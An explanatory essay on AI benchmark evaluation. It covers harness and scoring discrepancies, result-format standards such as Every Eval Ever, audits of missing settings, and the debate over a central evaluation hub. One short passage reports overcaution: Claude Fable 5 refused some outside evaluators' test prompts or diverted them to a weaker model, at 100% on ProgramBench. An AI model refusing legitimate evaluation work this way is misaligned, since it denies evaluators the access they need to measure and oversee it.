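# Shared governance and execution for AI evaluation: the case for a central evaluation hub

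## What is a shared evaluation hub?

A shared evaluation hub is a system that lists AI benchmarks in one place, runs them or accepts runs from others, and publishes comparable results under common rules. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as exam questions with an answer key or programming tasks with automatic tests. Researchers, companies and governments use benchmarks to compare AI models. Thousands of benchmarks exist, and their makers often have their own software, settings and ways of reporting scores, so two published scores for the same model may not be comparable. Some researchers want the field to build a shared hub, and various groups have already built parts of one.

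### How a task becomes a score

For example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scores 30.0% on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a benchmark of scientific computing work led by researchers at Stanford University.

Contributors proposed 920 tasks for the benchmark, reviewers approved 464 of the proposals, and the first release included 70 finished tasks, ranging from image reconstruction to theorem proving. The benchmark comes from the team behind Terminal-Bench, an older test in which an AI system works through a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of a Terminal-Bench task: a written instruction, a container (a sealed package of software that behaves like a small separate computer), a set of tests that check the result, and a reference solution. The reference solution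 proves that the task is solvable and that the tests accept a right answer. Task writers sometimes make mistakes that can cause a good system to fail. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a task that calls for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look for the script at one particular location.

The harness is the software that gives a model the tasks, collects its answers and computes the score. Terminal-Bench 2.0's official harness, Harbor, runs each task in its own container.

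A language model by itself only produces text. To work in a terminal, it needs a scaffold, the code around a model that lets it act as an agent, with tools, memory and a loop of steps. Terminal-Bench 2.0 comes with a plain one, Terminus-2, which passes the model's keystrokes to a terminal session, returns the output to the model and repeats. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) kept Terminus-2 unchanged because earlier studies may have started from different versions of the code, which makes their results hard to compare. The Science leaderboard ranks pairs of model and scaffold. Opus 5 runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in second place with 22.4%, runs inside OpenAI's Codex.

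*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) includes that pair in its definition of an agent. It calls the scaffold an "execution harness", and Anthropic uses "agent harness" and "scaffold" for the same thing. Readers who see "harness" in a paper therefore have to check whether it means part of the system being tested or the software that runs the test.

An evaluation also involves many settings. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 using Claude Code, version 2.1.211, with the model qwen3.7-plus. It fixed the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is, at 1.0, and set two further limits on which words the model could choose from. It switched on the model's reasoning mode, capped each reply at 65,536 tokens (word fragments), gave every attempt five hours, and kept the processor and memory limits that the benchmark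 prescribes for each task. Claude Code does not let its user set all of these values directly, so a relay program inside the container had to set them on every request to the model.

Safety filters count as a setting too. A score table that R&D World (2026) compiled lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 at 84.3, although both use the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The scores differ because Fable 5 switches to the older Opus 4.8 partway through a task when a filter fires.

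The scoring rule turns attempts into a number. *Meta-Task* (2026), a method for generating new terminal tasks, describes a script that runs the tests after the attempt and writes 1 to a file for a pass or 0 for a fail. Terminal-Bench-Science gave each model three attempts, or trials, at each of the 70 tasks, for a total of 210 trials per model. A score of 30.0% therefore corresponds to 63 passes.

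An agent's score depends on the rule used to combine its trials. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of success on every trial of every task, and the trials are independent. Its average score is 75%. Under pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three trials succeeds, the same agent scores 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Under pass^3, which requires all three trials to succeed, it scores 0.75³, or about 42%. If a leaderboard publishes only the average, outsiders cannot calculate the other scores. They need item-level results, meaning the model's output and score on each task.

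Last, somebody publishes the score. A score from the model's own developer is a first-party result, and a score from anyone else is a third-party result. The 30.0% for Opus 5 is third-party. Anthropic ran the same benchmark on its own setup and got 29.0%. For Fable 5, it got 24.7%, compared with 21.4% on the public leaderboard. *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) relays these figures with a standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by chance, of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. Both gaps are smaller than that, so the first-party and third-party scores here agree about as well as one could hope.

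### The proposal

The best-known wording of the hub idea comes from *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It names four properties that a modern benchmarking system should have. The first is "Unified", which means that all benchmarks would operate within a "single governance framework" and have "common interfaces, standardized result formats, and a shared execution environment". The paper likens the public ranking built on top of this system to a "HuggingFace for evaluation", where researchers could compare all models in one place without having to deal with incompatible harnesses. Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts a very large share of the openly available AI models and datasets, and people already go there to find them.

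Wohnig and colleagues also want the system to be comprehensive, covering every major kind of task and medium, and quality-controlled, with peer review of each test once it is public. They also want it to be "live", with new, unpublished tests continually added and older ones retired. This is meant to address contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, which inflates its score. Unification requires none of these properties. A system could put old, leaked benchmarks behind a common interface and still be unified. Wohnig and colleagues treat the four properties as a package, but an argument for one does not automatically support the others.

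The word "single" may also confuse readers, since the same authors call for "transparent yet decentralized governance" a few lines later. They probably want one rulebook that many parties enforce. In PeerBench, their prototype, outside validators write the tests and check one another's work, while a central server handles the uploads and publishes the leaderboard. They mention NIST (the US government's measurement institute), the industry consortium MLCommons, or a new non-profit foundation as possible hosts for such a service. They offer PeerBench as an addition to open benchmarks, which would stay available for practice and debugging.

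### Four layers

Their sentence on unification bundles together four layers that engineers and institutions can build, and have built, separately.

An interface is the agreed set of calls through which a harness or agent uses a benchmark, such as calls to list the tasks, start one and fetch the score. Without a common interface, somebody has to write an adapter, the code that connects one benchmark to one platform, for each combination that people want to use. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard set of calls, so that a benchmark's author wraps it once and any platform that follows the standard can use it. The author declares what the benchmark needs, such as a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and each user chooses where to run it, whether on a laptop, a rented cloud server or a university cluster.

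A result format is an agreed structure for recording a score and the settings that produced it. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) unify only this layer in *Every Eval Ever*, which they describe as "not a new evaluation harness". Each record lists who ran the test, on which model, with which settings, and how to read the metric, such as whether a lower number is better. Converters translate the output of existing harnesses into this form. By May 2026 contributors had filed more than 200,000 aggregate results, originally in 31 different formats. If two groups report different results for the same model on the same benchmark, the repository keeps both and shows the discrepancy, and Batzner and colleagues do not judge which is correct.

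The execution environment consists of the machines, containers and software in which a test runs. It should be treated as a separate layer because machine configuration alone can shift scores by more than the few points that separate the top models, as Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) presents a harness that runs agent tests in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, cutting evaluation time from weeks to hours. Kapoor and Stroebl used it to run 9 models on 9 benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or a little under two dollars each. The harness did not give the field a common interface. Lacoste and colleagues list it among several platforms that each have their own, along with Harbor, NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, and OpenEnv from Meta and Hugging Face.

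The fourth layer, the governance framework, is the set of rules on who admits benchmarks, runs tests, publishes scores, settles disputes and pays. Organisations can agree on at least some of these rules and still keep their own software. For example, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives third-party evaluators guidance on matters such as which settings to record, how many trials to run and which logs to keep. The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The guidance mentions Inspect and Moonshot as examples of software but prescribes neither.

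The Network holds that scoring criteria and graders should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings should be tailored somewhat when the aim is to find out the most a model can do. If a prompt suits one model and trips up another, the evaluator learns little about what the second can do. The guidance is only advisory and leaves much of governance unaddressed, with no procedure for admitting benchmarks to a common list or settling a disputed score.

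### Centralised, decentralised and federated governance

In centralised governance, one body admits the benchmarks, runs or approves the tests, and makes the final decision on scores. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of LiveBench, a benchmark that has regularly renewed questions and depends on a single team. In decentralised governance, many independent parties decide through a common procedure, such as voting or mutual review, and none can overrule the rest. Federated governance lies in between, with separate organisations keeping control of their own benchmarks and machines but agreeing to follow shared minimum rules and accept results that comply with them.

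Real projects tend to mix these forms. For example, anyone may contribute records to Every Eval Ever, but a small group of core maintainers has final authority over contested decisions. Who makes decisions is also a separate question from where the tests run, since a network of many equal partners could share one data centre, and a single strict authority could let everyone run the tests on their own computers.

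### Who evaluates models now

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the company's own assessments of its model's general capabilities and of the risks it poses in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Academic groups write many of the benchmarks and often run them too, as the Stanford-led team does for Terminal-Bench-Science.

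Some companies run evaluations as a business. Artificial Analysis combines nine sets of tests into an "Intelligence Index", on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November 2026. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task.

The non-profit METR (2026) assessed how far Mythos 5.1 could carry out AI research, under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model for a small number of tests. METR based its assessment mainly on other material, much of it from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The labels "first-party" and "third-party" do not describe this kind of assessment very well,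 because METR made the judgement but relied largely on Anthropic's data.

Governments are also working on AI evaluation. In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted a guide to benchmark practice and invited comments until the end of March 2026, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

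Outside evaluators can test only what the developer lets them access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully test Claude Fable 5 because the model refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%.

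## What goes wrong when evaluators use separate tools and formats?

Evaluators who use separate tools can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and readers often lack the information to find out why. In the best-known case, from 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on the MMLU benchmark with one evaluation harness and 48.8 with another.

### One exam, three ways to mark it

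MMLU is an exam of 14,042 four-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face included it in a public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, where readers noticed that LLaMA's score was far below the one in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the software used to run the test. The leaderboard used a harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, while Meta had adapted the original code from the Berkeley team that wrote MMLU. Stanford's harness, HELM, contained a third version of the test code.

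The prompts differed slightly. EleutherAI's harness, for instance, put the word "Choices" before the answers and left out the line that names the subject. The three programs also used different methods to determine which answer the model had chosen. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest as the model's answer. HELM took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and gave credit only if it was the right letter. If a model's most probable next token is "Zygote", but it gives the correct letter a higher probability than the other three, it gets a point from the original code but not from HELM. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, meaning the letter followed by the full text. Each of these is the product of the probabilities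 of all the tokens in the answer, so it also depends on the answer's length and wording.

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three versions, with these results in percent:

| Model | HELM | Original code | EleutherAI harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3 | 58.4 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.1 | 47.0 | 37.7 |
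| LLaMA 7B | 33.9 | 35.1 | 34.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 27.5 | 26.9 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

No fixed correction would convert one column's scores into another's. Moving from HELM to EleutherAI's harness lowers LLaMA 65B's score by 14.9 points but raises GPT-NeoX-20B's by 7.7, from roughly the level of random guessing to well above it. The ranking also changes, with Falcon-40B third under HELM and first under EleutherAI's harness.

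The Open LLM Leaderboard was a shared system that ran every model through the same harness, so its MMLU scores were comparable with one another. Yet it ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA 65B, while both other versions ranked LLaMA 65B higher. People started asking questions because a separate implementation had produced a different number, which counts against the idea that one common tool is enough.

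EleutherAI's contributors then changed their harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. Hugging Face still had reservations about the original method. The method may help weak models too much by restricting them to four letters, and it needs token probabilities, which the developers of closed models do not always give outsiders.

Not every evaluator adopted the method used by the original MMLU code and the Open LLM Leaderboard. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which maintains HELM, later reran MMLU on the major models to compare its scores with those from their developers. Its *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a different method, in which the model has to write the answer letter itself. All models got the same five worked examples per subject, and all except Claude got the same prompts,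 so even a project that aimed to standardise evaluation made an exception for one developer's models.

### Perplexity by the token and by the word

Evaluators can also agree on every detail of a run and still publish different numbers because they do the final division differently. Batzner and colleagues show this with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text, where lower is better. Researchers often use it to check whether a compressed model works about as well as the original.

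For each token in the text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Let L be the sum of these losses, T the number of tokens and W the number of words. Then:

- token perplexity = exp(L / T)
- word perplexity = exp(L / W)

The evaluation scripts that came with two compression methods, GPTQ and SpinQuant, use the first formula. EleutherAI's harness reports the second, along with versions that divide by bytes. On the WikiText dataset, the same L gives the following values:

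| Model | Token perplexity | Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Gap between the models | 5.39 | 3.50 |

The gap between Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B shrinks from about 5.4 in token perplexity to 3.5 in word perplexity, although neither model has changed, because the two models split text into tokens differently. Word perplexity equals token perplexity raised to the power of the average number of tokens per word, so the published values imply about 1.28 tokens per word for Llama-2-7B and 1.05 for OPT-6.7B. Llama-2's loss is spread over more tokens, which lowers its average loss per token. Word perplexity divides both models' losses by the same number of words, so it is probably the fairer way to compare models with different tokenizers.

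Llama-2-7B scores better on both word and token perplexity, but comparing one measure with the other is misleading. Suppose someone compresses Llama-2-7B, measures a word perplexity of 8.9, and looks up the original model in a paper that reports 5.47 per token. The compression would seem to have badly damaged the model, even though it raised word perplexity by only about 0.1.

This case doesn't require a common harness. Evaluators would only need to state which formula they used for each published number, and a reader who also had the token and word counts could convert one number into the other.

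### The same harness, run twice

Batzner and colleagues tested whether differences in results can be explained entirely by the use of separate harnesses. Using HELM, they reran three small models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen benchmarks and compared their scores item by item with the official HELM scores. To match the items, they computed a fingerprint from the text of each prompt and its reference answer, so two records counted as the same item only if the text was identical.

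Of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, 39 could be matched. The other three came from Entity-Matching, a benchmark built from pairs of product listings. The two runs each had 1,000 examples with the same identification numbers, but none of the examples were the same. HELM builds a table of candidates and draws 1,000 at random using a fixed seed, which should give the same examples every time. But the two runs used different versions of pandas, a common library for handling tables, and the newer version put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different rows. Anyone who matched the records by number would have compared unrelated questions without getting an error message.

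Pythia scored zero in HELM's official run on a benchmark of synthetic reasoning problems because of a fault in the setup, so the score didn't measure its reasoning. HELM cuts off an answer at the first line break, and Pythia's answers in that run began with one, which left them all empty. The official run had apparently reached the model through the hosting company Together.ai, whereas a new run used Hugging Face's software on local machines and got real answers, some of them correct.

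On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the official results and the new run agreed about 92% of the time for each of the three models. Chance could explain the disagreement without any fault in either run, because the benchmark runs models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes their answers partly random. If a model has a probability p of getting an item right, two independent runs agree on that item with probability p² + (1 − p)², because they can both succeed or both fail. A p of 0.5 gives 50% agreement, and a p of about 0.04 gives 92%. Real items differ in difficulty, which raises the agreement further, since two runs tend to succeed together on the easy ones and fail together on the hard ones. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the official files kept one answer per question and the new run kept five.

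Some smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues could not tell whether they came from numerical precision, a different copy of the model or something else in the serving software.

The study covers only three older models and short question-and-answer tasks, but it is fairly strong evidence that a common harness alone does not make results repeatable. The library versions and the route to the model also have to be the same, or at least recorded. They are seldom recorded. In the repository that Batzner and colleagues assembled, the platform that served the model is unknown or missing in 98% of rows.

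### How often can anyone check a score?

The cases so far show how scores diverge but not how often. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checks on 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They took most of these results from the same repository. Each of their three main percentages has a different denominator.

The first counts entries, each of which is one model on one benchmark with one metric. Of the 50,461 entries, 96.5% lack at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, the check covers only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of the answer. For agent benchmarks, it also covers the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and no agent entry had either. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and third parties had reported, the developers' records contained none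 of the basic settings, while the third parties' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

But a setting can be missing from this collection without being secret. Many of the records come from scraped leaderboards, and a leaderboard may describe its settings on a separate page. The method of collection can matter a lot, as the audit's figure for benchmark documentation shows. Reuel and colleagues report that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching "benchmark card", a summary generated automatically by another program. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and those without were 11% complete. The low median therefore probably reflects which benchmarks had a card more than how well their makers documented them. The 96.5% may have a similar weakness, though it is so high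 that the real figure is unlikely to be small.

The second percentage covers pairs of a model and a benchmark, regardless of the metric. Of 49,865 pairs, 98.2% have results from only one party, so there is no second party's result to compare them with. The share reported only by the developer is 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones, but only 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

The third percentage covers the few cases where scores can be compared. In 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%) where two or more organisations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, the scores differ by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues also report these disagreements as a share of all pairs with more than one reporter, about 900 in total, and that figure is only 7.2%. It is probably so much lower because most of these pairs have no metric in common. The 51.9% figure is more informative about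 how often comparable scores disagree, but it rests on 181 groups, and nobody knows whether they resemble the other 98%.

The threshold is also crude because it is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling variance, the differences that arise by chance between repeated runs. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs with identical settings will differ by more than five points over 40% of the time. With 10,000 questions, this would almost never happen. Most models answer more consistently than this, so the effect is usually smaller, but some of the 94 disagreements may be noise.

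Some differences between reported scores are too large to be due to chance. Three organisations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and their figures range from 84.7% to 98.9%.

A third kind of error comes from ambiguous names. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the audit lists "Llama 3.2" at 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and the two organisations may well have tested different sizes. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have matched some benchmark names incorrectly, which would exaggerate the disagreement between scores.

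### Which of these faults would a hub cure?

Common tools would fix much of this. If everyone had used one harness, LLaMA 65B would have had one MMLU score. A common result format with a field for the formula would prevent the confusion over perplexity. A fixed execution environment would have kept the same version of pandas for the original HELM run and the rerun, and requiring every record to include the temperature and length limit would directly address the problem behind the 96.5% figure. These remedies belong to separate layers, so the evidence supports common rules and better records more directly than it supports a single institution.

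The shortage of second measurements is a harder problem for the hub's supporters. If a hub ran every test once and everybody relied on the result, each model's score on each benchmark would still come from only one source. The hub might make the shortage worse, because independent groups would have less reason to repeat the tests. The empty Pythia answers were in the official records of a respected shared harness, and they were discovered when somebody else reran the test. A hub would therefore need to pay for repeat runs, or at least accept outside results and show them beside its own.

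Agents are also hard to compare because an evaluation tests the scaffold along with the model. Batzner and colleagues compare results from a single leaderboard for CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the computations behind scientific papers. With the Claude Code scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% and the older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2%. With the CORE-Agent scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% and Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%. A hub could make conditions uniform by requiring one scaffold, but someone would still have to choose it, and that choice would determine which of these two models ranked first.

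Other faults lie in the benchmarks themselves. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) rescored published runs from eight agent benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests. Correcting those errors reordered neighbouring agents no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes would. Running such a benchmark on identical machines would still reproduce its errors.

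Hu also argues that much of saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best models, comes from recording only whether an agent passed, which the usual remedy of harder tasks doesn't address. On ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests, the contest scores separate the ten best systems, but all ten tie when graded only on whether they match the median human. In a rerun of Terminal-Bench, models that tied on passes and fails differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the tests discard. Hu proposes graded credit instead. A hub would not necessarily adopt it, since it could just as easily standardise the pass mark. But it could help indirectly by publishing raw results, since Hu was able to rescore these benchmarks because their runs had been released.

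Running evaluations on a shared machine would not fix contamination either, because a model that has trained on the test questions would still get an inflated score. A hub could keep its questions secret, but that is a separate measure with its own drawbacks.

The last problem is poor validity, which means that a score does not measure what its readers want to know. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, writes that a benchmark can be a compass, which shows whether models are getting better, without being a certificate that a model is fit for a particular use. The paper cites interviews in which practitioners of all kinds used benchmarks to compare models, but those in product and policy work often found them inadequate for real decisions. They complained that the benchmarks had vague targets and did not reflect actual use. A common interface does not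 fix poor validity, and it might do some harm if a tidy official table leads people to trust the scores more than they should.

### Do rankings hold where scores do not?

Some researchers would say that the variation in scores matters less than it seems, because models often keep the same order even when their scores change. In the MMLU comparison, HELM and EleutherAI's harness give different orders for only 3 of the 28 pairs of models.

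Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes the fullest case for rankings. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) concedes much to the critics, including that competition gives a skewed picture of what models can do. In an essay of the same title for the institute, he still argues that rankings are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Absolute scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models often does.

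His evidence is mainly from image recognition in the 2010s, when the standard test was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Koyejo recounts that when researchers built a fresh ImageNet test set in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost exactly the same order. *ImageNot* (2024) trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in nearly everything except size, and found the same ranking.

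Hardt does not claim that this holds for today's language models. He believes that AI benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", according to Quanta Magazine's October interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). His essay gives two reasons why the old stability has gone.

One problem is unequal preparation. The ImageNet-era models all trained on the same data, but language models train on whatever their developers collect. Some have seen far more material that resembles the test, so a worse model may score higher. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), which Hardt co-wrote, measured the effect with 61 language models and 24 benchmarks. The benchmarks ranked the unmodified models in conflicting ways, even when the benchmarks tested similar skills or the models came from the same family. When every model first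 received the same additional training for each benchmark, the rankings largely agreed. This partly solves the problem, but it measures a model's potential rather than the product people use. Evaluators also can't apply it to a closed model unless the developer lets them train it.

The other reason concerns rankings that combine many tasks. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average position, and model A beats model B on two benchmarks but loses on a third. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models enter, which come last on the first two benchmarks but land between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that benchmark and now averages 2.0, while B still averages 1.67 and takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt connects this with voting theory, where no method of combining rankings is perfect, and concludes that combined rankings become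 more sensitive to irrelevant changes as the tasks become more diverse. This is awkward for a hub meant to cover every major kind of task and also publish one overall table.

Hardt's evidence also applies only partly to fragmentation. In the ImageNet studies, each ranking came from one procedure applied to every model, and only the data changed between rankings. But readers of AI scores often see tables in which each developer has tested its own model in its own way. Such a table could list LLaMA 65B's 48.8 from EleutherAI's harness beside LLaMA 30B's 58.3 from HELM. The smaller model would appear to win by almost ten points, even though all three programs in Hugging Face's comparison put the larger one ahead. So even people who care only about the order need the same procedure within each table, though different tables can use different procedures.

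Some readers need to know a model's absolute score. Koyejo points out that a company can try a model before committing to it, while a regulator often has to decide on public evidence before a system is in use, and developers will optimise for whatever threshold the regulator sets. If that threshold were 60% on MMLU, LLaMA 65B would have passed when tested with HELM and failed when tested with EleutherAI's harness.

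## How does a common result format work?

A common result format gives every score the same labelled fields, so a program can read results from a harness, a leaderboard or a research paper in the same way. The main example is Every Eval Ever, which the EvalEval Coalition launched in February 2026. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host the coalition, a group of researchers who study how people evaluate AI. Every Eval Ever consists of a schema (the list of fields and the rules for filling them in) and a public repository of results in that format.

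### The five blocks of a record

A record is a text file that covers one test run of one model. Batzner and colleagues divide its fields into five blocks.

The first block describes the source. The contributor states which organisation supplied the result and whether the score comes from the log of a test run or from a paper or leaderboard. Another field gives the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer, so readers can tell first-party from third-party results.

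The second block identifies the model and how the evaluator accessed it. Evaluators who used an online service name that service, which the schema calls the inference platform, while those who ran the model on their own machines name the serving software and its version. Investigators had to search old files for this information when the rerun of Pythia produced real answers and the official HELM run produced only empty ones.

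The third block contains the generation settings, including the temperature, the maximum length of an answer and the text at which the model has to stop. For agents, it can also contain the tools and the limits on the run. Contributors leave out any setting they don't know instead of entering the usual default.

The fourth block contains the scores, with one entry for each metric. Each entry gives the possible range and whether lower is better, since 0.31 would be a good score on a measure of toxic language but a poor one on most programming tests. It can also include a standard error. Word perplexity and token perplexity have different metric names so that a program doesn't average them.

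The optional last block holds item-level results in a companion file. Each line has the prompt, the model's output, the reference answer and the score for one question. For an agent, it has the whole exchange of messages, including every tool call.

About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the draft schema, and about 110 more commented informally. A field was included only if at least one existing tool or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for understanding or reusing a score, and other evaluators could probably supply it. The schema therefore follows current practice fairly closely. A setting that nobody reports yet would not get its own field, although contributors can put it in a free-form section.

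### One record, field by field

The EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* includes a result for Grok 2, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants that can use tools:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | GAIA/grok_grok-2-1212/1744625852.0 |
| Schema version | 0.2.2 |
| Record created | 1775627805.978847 (8 April 2026) |
| Model | grok/grok-2-1212 |
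| Evaluator | Arcadia Impact |
| Type of source | evaluation run |
| Relationship to developer | third party |
| Harness | Inspect, version 0.3.87 |
| Benchmark | GAIA |
| Metric | accuracy, a proportion from 0 to 1 |
| Lower is better | false |
| Score | 0.038461538461538464 |

This is more information than is in most published tables. Arcadia Impact ran the test itself, using a known version of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, and Grok 2 got about 3.8% of the answers right. The long number in the identifier is a time stamp for 14 April 2025, which is probably when the test ran, although the contributor guide recommends using the time the record was created.

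The record also has two problems. First, the benchmark field contains only "GAIA", but the score is probably for just the hardest of GAIA's three levels. The score is exactly 1/26, which suggests one right answer out of 26, and that level has 26 questions in the public validation set, while GAIA as a whole has several hundred. Anyone who compared this score with one for the whole benchmark would underestimate Grok 2. Second, the part of the model's name before the slash should be the developer, xAI, but it is "grok", so a program that groups results by company might count Grok as a separate company. Both entries are ordinary text in the right place, so an automatic format check would accept them.

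### How results get in

Few people would fill in these fields by hand, so the project relies on its converters, three of which handle logs from widely used harnesses.

Inspect keeps nearly everything about a run in one log file. Its converter can recover the prompt template, tools, run limits and, if another language model graded the answers, that model's name and instructions. HELM spreads a run over several files, and the converter needs four of them. A fifth file holds the averages, and without it the record may have no overall score. EleutherAI's harness puts many tasks into one results file, which the converter splits into a record for each task. The converter can add item-level results only if the evaluator set the harness to save them.

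The converters sometimes have to guess. EleutherAI's harness often stores the model's details as a single line of text, which the converter parses using rules of thumb. If an item in the harness's log has no numerical score, the converter enters a score of 0 and marks the answer as wrong, although the schema forbids that kind of silent default for settings. A researcher who used such records to study which questions are hard would overestimate the difficulty of those items.

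Volunteers have written more converters for public leaderboards, including those of SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Artificial Analysis. A validation program checks every submission for required fields, data types and permitted values, and warns about likely duplicates. A core maintainer then reviews the submission and adds it. These checks can't show whether a plausible score is correct.

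By May 2026 the repository covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results from 31 formats. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* puts the total at around 229,000 results. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all these tests would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending on the prices of the models. They assume 1,000 questions per benchmark and only 120 tokens per question, not counting any grading by another model. The true cost is probably far higher, because agents use many more tokens. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs alone cost about $40,000.

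### Incomplete, permanent and conflicting records

The schema accepts partial records. A contributor has to name the source, the harness, the model and the result, but may enter "unknown" for the harness and can leave out the generation settings entirely. The table shows how often contributors filled in some of the fields, averaged over the 31 formats:

| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
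| Link to the benchmark's source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum answer length | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |

Even these figures make the repository's records look more complete than they are, because they give every format equal weight. A small leaderboard with careful records counts as much as alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, which supplied 71% of the results. When each row counts equally instead, the figure for the inference platform is only about 2%. The figure for temperature may well fall too, since papers often leave the setting out of their tables.

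A stricter schema would have kept out most of this material. Whether that would have been better depends on how the records are used. Incomplete records can show that two groups got different scores, and which models and benchmarks nobody has tested, but they often lack the details needed to explain why the scores differ. The people running the project hope evaluators will report more when the gaps are visible, but it is too early to tell.

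Each run also gets its own random identifier. An identifier calculated from the model, benchmark and settings would often have been the same for different runs, because so many settings are missing. Random identifiers avoid this problem but allow duplicates. If one result reaches the repository from both a paper and a leaderboard, it gets two identifiers, and whoever analyses the data has to notice that it is the same result.

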